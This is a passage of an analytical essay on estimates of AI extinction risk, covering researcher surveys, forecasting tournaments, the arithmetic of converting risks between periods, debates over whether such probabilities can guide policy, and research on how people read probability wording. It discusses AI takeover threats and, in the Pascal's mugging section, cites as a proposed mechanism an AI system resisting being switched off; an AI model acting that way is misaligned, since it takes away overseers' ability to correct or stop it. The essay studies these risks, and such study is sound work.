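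Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction. Respondents may mostly have been thinking of disempowerment, and some wrote in other fears. The answer format is another problem. She cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that the effect would replicate, and points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. Running the same experiment on AI researchers would address the problem better than these arguments do.

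AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers and a response rate of about 10 percent. The mean had hardly changed since 2023. The median had doubled from 5 percent only if the question's wording was the same, because the loss-of-control wording already had a median of 10 percent in 2023. The answers were also nearly two years old on publication and predate the summer's hacks. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nevertheless cited the median as a current view in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), shortening the outcome to "kills us all".

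Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the same survey as 1, 10 and 25 percent. About three quarters of these researchers therefore put the chance of a permanent disaster for humanity at 1 percent or more, and few other technologies have developers who would accept that figure. Given this overlap, Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is too strong.

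Two smaller surveys found a similar spread of estimates that autumn. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in early October, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it.

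*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The paper cautions that the answers probably reflect training data, including published expert polls. They therefore do not independently support the researchers' median.

### What forecasters expect

People who know how AI works don't necessarily know how to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought together 89 domain experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. According to Hadshar, the participants deliberated in four stages designed to encourage accurate predictions.

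The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The AI experts' median was 3 percent, with a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 10 percent, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75 percent. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (washparkprophet, 2023) explains that the organisers counted an event as extinction only if it left no more than 5,000 people alive. For all causes combined, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and the domain experts put it at 6 percent.

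Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with short deadlines. That is a reason to listen to them, but nobody has a track record on questions about 2100.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's estimate changed much after they discussed their disagreements. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a major fall in population and very low wellbeing, the median estimates were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics evidently saw a serious risk from AI, but expected the harm to take longer or to be less severe than an existential catastrophe.

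*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures, from the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel (19 May to 10 June 2026). Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. In the rapid case, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimates for the same years were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

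The institute's summary compares forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecasts were 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. In 2022 superforecasters thought extinction far less likely than experts did, but in 2026 they thought serious accidents and attacks slightly more likely than experts did. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which are close to present harms.

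### Converting between periods

These estimates run to 2030, 2050, 2100 or no date at all. To compare two of them, one can convert each into a yearly rate. If the risk is the same every year and adds up to 10 percent over ten years, the yearly probability $p$ satisfies

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.10,$$

which gives $p = 1-0.9^{1/10}$, or about 1.05 percent. The answer is slightly more than 1 percent because each year's risk applies only if the disaster has not already happened. At the same rate the total would reach 22 percent after 24 years, roughly the time left until 2050, and 65 percent after a century.

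The AI Impacts question with a time limit had a median answer of 5 percent within 100 years, or about 0.05 percent a year. A 10 percent risk over a decade is about twenty times that yearly rate, although 10 percent sounds like only twice as much as 5 percent.

The survey's main question set no time period, so its answers cannot be converted to annual probabilities. A researcher who answered 5 percent while thinking of the next 20 years was implying about 0.26 percent a year, while one thinking of the next thousand years was implying about 0.005 percent. The answers don't show which period a researcher had in mind, so nobody can compare them with Hubinger's figure.

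Small errors in the stated period can also change the yearly risk that a forecast implies. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period correctly as "the next decade" in the article, but as "this decade" in the summary above it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, warns readers against the number but gives its deadline as 2030. A 10 percent risk between September 2026 and the end of 2030 would mean a yearly rate of about 2.4 percent, more than double what Hubinger's forecast implies.

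Assuming a constant rate only makes estimates easier to compare. A researcher who expects superintelligence around 2030 would put most of the danger in the years just after it, and might think the risk small by 2060 if humanity had survived. The expert panel's medians for rapid progress work out to a risk of just over 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards.

### Whether anyone can estimate it

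The arithmetic assumes that the estimates are reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) think that governments should not make that assumption. They reposted their 2024 essay because "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of doom, had become so prominent in public debate. They consider the new estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

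Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people trust probabilities because they usually come from a sound method. An insurer counts past fires, and an astronomer calculates an asteroid's orbit. AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody has a validated model of how it would, so any probability given for it is a guess that looks like a measurement. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, and the two want policymakers to ask for it with AI forecasts too. They also question the legitimacy of policy based on such guesses, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could accept, and a scientist's gut feeling doesn't provide one.

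They favour using numbers in most forecasting, and they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

Grace replies that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, is betting on the size of the benefits and harms whether or not it writes the numbers down. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The surveys also refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which did not require precise forecasts. She does not call the forecasts reliable, and she thinks that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

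Narayanan and Kapoor advise policies that suit a range of possible risks, but they also claim that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, raised a different objection: if the risk can't be forecast, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Englander is right about that, and Grace is right that people who avoid numbers are still guessing. But whether an estimate is good enough to justify a policy depends on what the policy costs. Making companies report dangerous incidents is probably worthwhile whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 20 percent. A ban on advanced AI would cost far more, so the case for it depends much more on which figure is closer to the truth, and no one has a method for settling that.

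Forecasts of AI catastrophe may be partly testable. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project, involving the forecasting researcher and psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which automated forecasters predict AI disasters of many sizes. The smallest involve the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, so people can check those predictions in time to learn from them. Repeated failure with small disasters would be a good reason to ignore the forecasts of larger ones, though success would not prove that anyone can predict extinction. So far these forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

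### Who calls the probability low

Some people still defend the 2009 panel's "low likelihood," but on different grounds. In Bet On It's *AGI Doom AMA*, the economist Bryan Caplan gives any specific extreme outcome a low probability because most of the strange things people imagine never happen. He admits that AI doom seems more likely to him now than it did decades ago, because AI has advanced faster than he expected. His rule is a sensible starting point, but it works best for detailed scenarios. "AI kills everyone" covers many scenarios, so some would remain even if most were ruled out.

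Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate all the information people receive. The danger of centralised control doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely, and some catastrophes could be easier to cause if a few companies controlled the most powerful systems.

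Hinton argues that a system smarter than people would have many ways to do harm. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him on engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos AI could cause "just by talking to people". Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind research scientist, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss, SMARTmania reported. Nanda and Irving spoke in an interview series whose makers admit that they recruited through their own contacts and included too many safety researchers for the group to be representative.

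Experts may disagree partly because sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. But in the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought hard about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or only somewhat higher than those of other respondents, so more reading would probably not end the disagreement.

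In their written reasons, the expert panellists broadly accepted that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. Their median estimate for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid-progress case than in the slow one. They also disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Anyone who tells the public that experts consider a catastrophe unlikely is therefore also passing on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and perhaps of how governments will react.

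People who expect rapid AI progress can still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that no single system can take control of the future because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. In the same debate, he gave a 5 percent chance that every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon by 2050. Five percent was also the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, where some respondents would surely have counted that outcome as extinction.

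## Deciding whether an unlikely catastrophe should be discussed in public

People who have seen these estimates may not know whether the risk is nearer 0.1 percent or 10 percent, but they still have to decide whether to talk about it. In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial advising against it, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

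*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' two complaints. One was that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other to develop AI. The race brings technology companies investment, weakens the case for regulating them and makes a catastrophic war with AI weapons more likely. The other was that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation.

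In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar appeal, asking people to recognise when science fiction "is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems.

Both of the editors' complaints are about the effects of talking about extinction, so they could be right even if the danger is real. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about extinction had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. They also noted that academics, politicians and philanthropists had signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Uuk, a co-author, isn't a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.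 But critics could still rebut the finding by producing evidence that the warnings led to the investment.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied that July in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Connelly was then the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Price had been its academic director. They called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and urged the journal to reconsider.

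Price (2024) developed the reply on his own in *Big bang, low bar*. His principle is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for the principle as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that scientists and journalists could be held accountable for forgetting it.

Price took from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, the idea that the burden of proof depends on which mistake does more damage. Emergency room doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing an existential risk is by far the worse mistake, so people who want to set the risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want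 to examine it. He objected that the editors of *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to dismiss the risk, though he did not claim to know that it was high.

His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that it was too dangerous, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

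NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that on the managers' figure NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that the chance of success on a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

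Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA study of 30 years of flights, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Orr (2015) cites the study as putting the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12.

Price wants a much stricter standard for AI than the Shuttle's and suggests commercial aviation's. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day. He assumes three serious accidents a year, or about one in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

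Price doesn't say whether one flight in the comparison corresponds to a year of AI development, a single new model or the whole future of the technology, but with current estimates this hardly matters. Even the 0.12 percent by 2100 from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreement is 12,000 times Price's limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it is still more than 150 times the limit in any one year. A listener can therefore reject Hinton's 10 percent and still be well above the level at which Price would allow anyone to ignore the risk. People who put the probability at zero, as Jensen Huang does for 2030, fall below that level.

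### When the argument for a tiny probability is wrong

How sure can anyone be of zero, or of one in a million? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument contains no mistake. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. Then

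$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

The expert's report supplies only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening if it is. The total is

$$0.000001\times 0.999+0.01\times 0.001\approx 0.000011,$$

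or about 1.1 in 100,000, which is eleven times what the report claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the expert went back and refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction rates also leave out errors that nobody notices.

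Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Part of the reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and the stars are still there. But if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on surviving planets could consider the question, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw. They corrected for it and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

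Some scientists have claimed far more certainty than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. It is hard to see how anyone could trust a chain of human reasoning that much.

The weak point of the formula is the 1 percent. This is the probability one would give the catastrophe if the argument for safety turned out to be worthless, and in the case of AI, experts disagree mostly about this number. Replacing it with one in a million makes the total one in a million. The formula therefore can't show that AI is dangerous, but it does show that a tiny estimate needs more support than a single argument can give.

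Allowing for a flaw in the argument also makes little difference to estimates that aren't tiny. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, the superforecasters' estimate stays at 0.38 percent. Very high estimates fall, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might think that Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, if sound, makes it 99 percent certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone. If she allows a 30 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 percent risk in that case, her overall estimate should be about 71 percent.

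### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster can always outweigh its low probability, a person could demand almost anything by describing one. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier, into a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the promise is worth 100 on average, so he hands over the wallet.

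Price's principle is open to this objection because he never says how quickly the acceptable risk should fall as the stakes rise. NASA's managers claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a crew of seven. If the acceptable risk falls in proportion to the number of lives at stake, the equivalent for eight billion people is about 1 in 110 trillion. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, nobody could be that confident about anything new, so the rule would prohibit every new technology that someone had imagined could end the world.

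Price calls the objection reasonable, but says that in practice people will have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He also thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

His second answer works for anyone who accepts the surveys even roughly. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and people routinely insure their houses against less likely losses. The answer is less persuasive to Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that anybody has good grounds for a number. The mugger could also tell his victim that the probability was high. Appealing to expertise doesn't help much when the experts disagree and some of them think that the people raising the concern have no relevant expertise.

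A better answer is that the mugger chooses the size of the reward after hearing Pascal's probability and offers no mechanism that Pascal could examine. Ord and colleagues make a related point: dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. Researchers who warn about AI do propose mechanisms, such as a system that resists being switched off because it could not pursue its goal otherwise. Critics can check these mechanisms for mistakes, and engineers can test parts of them.

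A warning about AI can become a Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by citing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The mugger in the original thought experiment claims magical powers, which *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint on the grounds that there is an infinitesimal chance an everyday action could affect that future. A speaker who multiplies trillions of unborn people by a minute chance of saving them is arguing the same way. It is better to leave such calculations out when talking to the public, since the deaths of people now alive are reason enough to care about a 1 percent risk.

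### The cost of a false alarm

Hospitals can tolerate many false alarms because a blood test is cheap. Price applies the hospital's priorities to AI without estimating how much harm a false alarm would do, or how often similar warnings have been wrong. The *Challenger* disaster can't show how often such warnings are wrong, because he chose it as a case in which the engineers were right, and launches that went well despite objections do not become famous.

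The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it, and a needless ban on advanced AI would do far more harm than needless safety research. Banning a harmless technology is more like convicting an innocent person than ordering a needless blood test, and in a criminal court the accuser carries the burden of proof. Price uses the court to show that burdens of proof can be unequal, but the example also shows that the burden can shift to those raising the alarm as the proposed response becomes more drastic.

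The *Nature* editors worry that talk of all-powerful machines could start an arms race between governments to build them. If it does, a warning could add to the danger it describes. Price quotes the editors' remark that such talk helps technology firms, but he treats it as an attack on the scientists' motives and does not address whether the talk has that effect.

### Research, policy and publicity

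"We should take this seriously" can mean that the risk deserves research, that it deserves laws, or that everyone should hear about it. People on both sides tend to treat these as one conclusion.

The case for research is the easiest to make, and Ord and colleagues argue for nothing beyond it. They recommend that independent groups check one another's calculations, and that one team estimate the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger. They note that governments spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, although experts put the annual chance of a large one at about one in a billion. That work can be done with telescopes and funding, without frightening the public.

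A law has to reduce a risk by enough to justify what the law costs. Ord and colleagues show how demanding this can be with the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to open near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk left over from a flawed safety argument has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low, but they asked for further analysis by a group that was not limited to physicists rather than a permanent ban.

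Publicizing an unlikely catastrophe needs its own justification, which is that people will be better off, or will act better, for having heard about it. Feynman came close to giving one when he wrote that NASA owed the citizens who paid for it frank and honest information, so that they could decide wisely how to use their limited resources. He was also angry that NASA had encouraged ordinary people to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of them, the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, died on *Challenger*. His argument is stronger for AI, because nobody can opt out of living in a world with advanced AI the way McAuliffe could have declined to fly.

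An institution can be frank about an unlikely catastrophe without campaigning about it. NASA could have published its engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle, and explained it to anyone who asked, without making it the theme of every broadcast. Similarly, a scientific institution can publish its members' estimates of extinction risk from AI, with their reasons and disagreements, and still devote most of its public communication to present harms such as fraud or biased decisions. Hiding the estimates would be much harder to defend than choosing not to promote them.

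Mass publicity makes most sense when a worthwhile policy can't pass without public support. A minister can probably fund safety research or require companies to report incidents even if few voters have heard of the idea. Stopping some of the world's richest companies from building their next product probably requires voters' support, so people who favour that have a good reason to address the whole public. They would also have to show that publicity is likely to produce that policy rather than a faster race to build AI or a poorly drafted law. Price's principle doesn't help them show this, because it concerns how likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention, not how the public will respond.

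## Putting a small probability into words and numbers

Research on climate reports suggests that many readers would misunderstand a scientist who described the chance of a catastrophe only with a phrase like the 2009 panel's "low likelihood". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a fixed scale for such phrases, in which "unlikely" means a probability below 33 percent, "very unlikely" below 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1 percent.

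### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's probability phrases as intended. They had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few slightly altered. After each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, and some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence.

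| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the median estimate was about one in three for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely." The table of definitions hardly helped. Volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each phrase allowed, and only 7.5 percent of those with the table kept "very unlikely" entirely below 10 percent, compared with 4.6 percent of those without it. Putting a range in the sentence worked better, but the median estimate for "very unlikely" was still 17 percent when the stated range was below 10 percent.

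Confusing wording may account for some of this confusion, but it probably doesn't explain the 33 percent. Budescu and colleagues reworded four of the sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely", and some became double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who loses track of the negatives may well leave the slider near the middle. But two of the three "very unlikely" sentences kept the IPCC's phrase, and all three got similar answers.

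The problem also occurs outside Illinois and in languages other than English. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported on 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 percent of people interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as the IPCC does, and 40 percent did when they also saw the numbers. People tended to overestimate the low probabilities and underestimate the high ones.

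So a phrase meant to reassure people about AI could leave them thinking the risk is one in three. The IPCC's vocabulary also can't distinguish between the very small probabilities that much of the argument about AI concerns. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 and Price's limit of one in 10 million, though the first is 38,000 times the second. Budescu and colleagues recommend keeping the words and adding a range each time. They also want writers to define the event precisely, because readers who disagree about what counts as an "abrupt" change will disagree about its probability too. Readers can disagree in the same way about what counts as an "AI catastrophe."

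### Percentages and "1 in 20"

Five percent and 1 in 20 are the same probability, but people can react to them differently. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient, "Mr Jones", from a mental hospital. Of the clinicians who read that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of committing a violent act, 21 percent refused to discharge him, compared with 41 percent of those who read the same risk as 20 out of every 100 similar patients. Slovic and his colleagues thought the second wording made clinicians picture violent patients.

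Mr Jones's doctor can count other patients, but a "1 in 20" chance of an AI catastrophe has no such group behind it, since nobody has observed 20 civilisations building advanced AI. The format may therefore make a personal judgement sound like a record of past cases, which is the confusion Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. A percentage can mislead in the same way, but it doesn't lead readers to imagine 19 other cases.

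The form "1 in X" is also awkward for comparing risks, because the larger number stands for the smaller risk. Grimes and Snively (1999) asked women at a clinic which of two risks was greater. When the risks were given as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73 percent answered correctly, but only 56 percent did when the same risks were given as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. The superforecasters' figure is 1 in 263, or about 4 in 1,000, and the AI researchers' median of 5 percent is 1 in 20, or 50 in 1,000. The figures per 1,000 are easier to compare, though the two groups answered different questions.

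A fixed denominator doesn't remove every distortion, because large numbers frighten people on their own. Yamagishi (1997) found that students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A campaigner who wants 5 percent to sound worse can therefore call it 500 in 10,000 without lying.

The format may also affect the estimates that people give. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, people who answered as "1 in X" gave far lower estimates, but they had also seen examples of rare events, so the result can't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect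 among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the participants in the experiment were members of the public, whom a public message has to reach.

### Comparisons with familiar risks

Karger and colleagues' experiment included death by lightning among its rare events. Even 0.1 percent looks very large next to the probability of being killed by lightning, and people who start from that probability may pick a tiny number for extinction just to stay close to it.

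People who warn about AI usually compare it to a vehicle. Long before Hinton talked about a bus, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it see a 10 percent chance of a crash. The comparison vividly shows that 10 percent is a lot when everyone on board would die. But by Price's rough figure of one serious accident in 10 million flights, this plane is a million times as dangerous as a normal one, and the passenger can take another flight.

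A surgeon could recommend an operation with the same 10 percent risk to a patient who would otherwise die within days. The plane and the operation both convey the probability correctly, but each adds a judgement about what happens if people refuse. People who think advanced AI will cure most diseases will prefer the operation, while those who think the world can wait will prefer the plane, and neither comparison can settle who is right.

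It is also hard to guess which comparisons people will accept. A 1988 manual for managers of chemical plants ranked types of risk comparison by how acceptable they should be to the public. Roth and colleagues (1990) had people rate 14 examples and found little relation between their ratings and the manual's ranking. Comparisons with dice and coins are duller, but they don't bring in a judgement about alternatives. For example, a 5% chance is slightly smaller than the chance of getting four heads in a row.

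### Ranges and single figures

A range seems more honest than a single figure when the evidence is poor, and readers notice how wide it is. Budescu and colleagues showed some volunteers the IPCC's full ranges and others narrower ones. The lowest and highest probabilities that people thought the authors could mean by "very unlikely" were 20 percentage points apart with the full range and 12 with the narrow one. Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range wherever the data justify one.

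Communicators can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, using facts such as unemployment figures. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. But there is a true unemployment figure, and statisticians know roughly how far off their estimate may be, so these experiments can't show how people react to a range around a guess.

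For AI, the hard part is knowing what a range describes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hubinger's "over 10%" beside Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and Musk's "as high as 20%". Hubinger gave only a lower limit, Musk gave only an upper one, and Hinton gave both, but only as a gut feeling. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. That range measures disagreement among researchers, each of whom may have had a narrower range in mind. A writer who prints "1 to 25 percent" should say that it is a spread of opinions, or readers will take it for a margin of error.

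### Probability neglect

People sometimes hardly use a probability even when they understand it, although the work on wording above relies on their doing so. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70 percent chose the money, but when each had only a 1 percent chance, 65 percent preferred the kiss. The chance fell equally for both prizes, so the choice shouldn't flip under any theory that multiplies a prize's value by a weight that depends only on its probability.

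In the experiment most relevant to catastrophe, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock, described as painful but not dangerous.

| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid losing the money when the chance of the loss rose from 1% to 99%. They paid less than 50% more to avoid the shock when its chance rose by the same amount. Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation is that the mere possibility of a shock produces dread, and a higher probability adds little to it.

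In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *probability neglect* for the tendency of people gripped by strong emotion to focus on how bad an outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk ten times greater. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both. The study was small. The mean payment also still rose with the risk in the gruesome version, so those students hadn't ignored the probability altogether.

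Sunstein feared that public alarm about remote dangers would push governments into wasteful laws. He suspected that discussing such a danger tends to increase fear even when the discussion is mostly reassuring, and that the best remedy may be to change the subject. The 2009 panel gave AI researchers much the same advice. This advice is sensible when a risk is remote, but a government has to be sure of that before following it, and experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is a remote risk.

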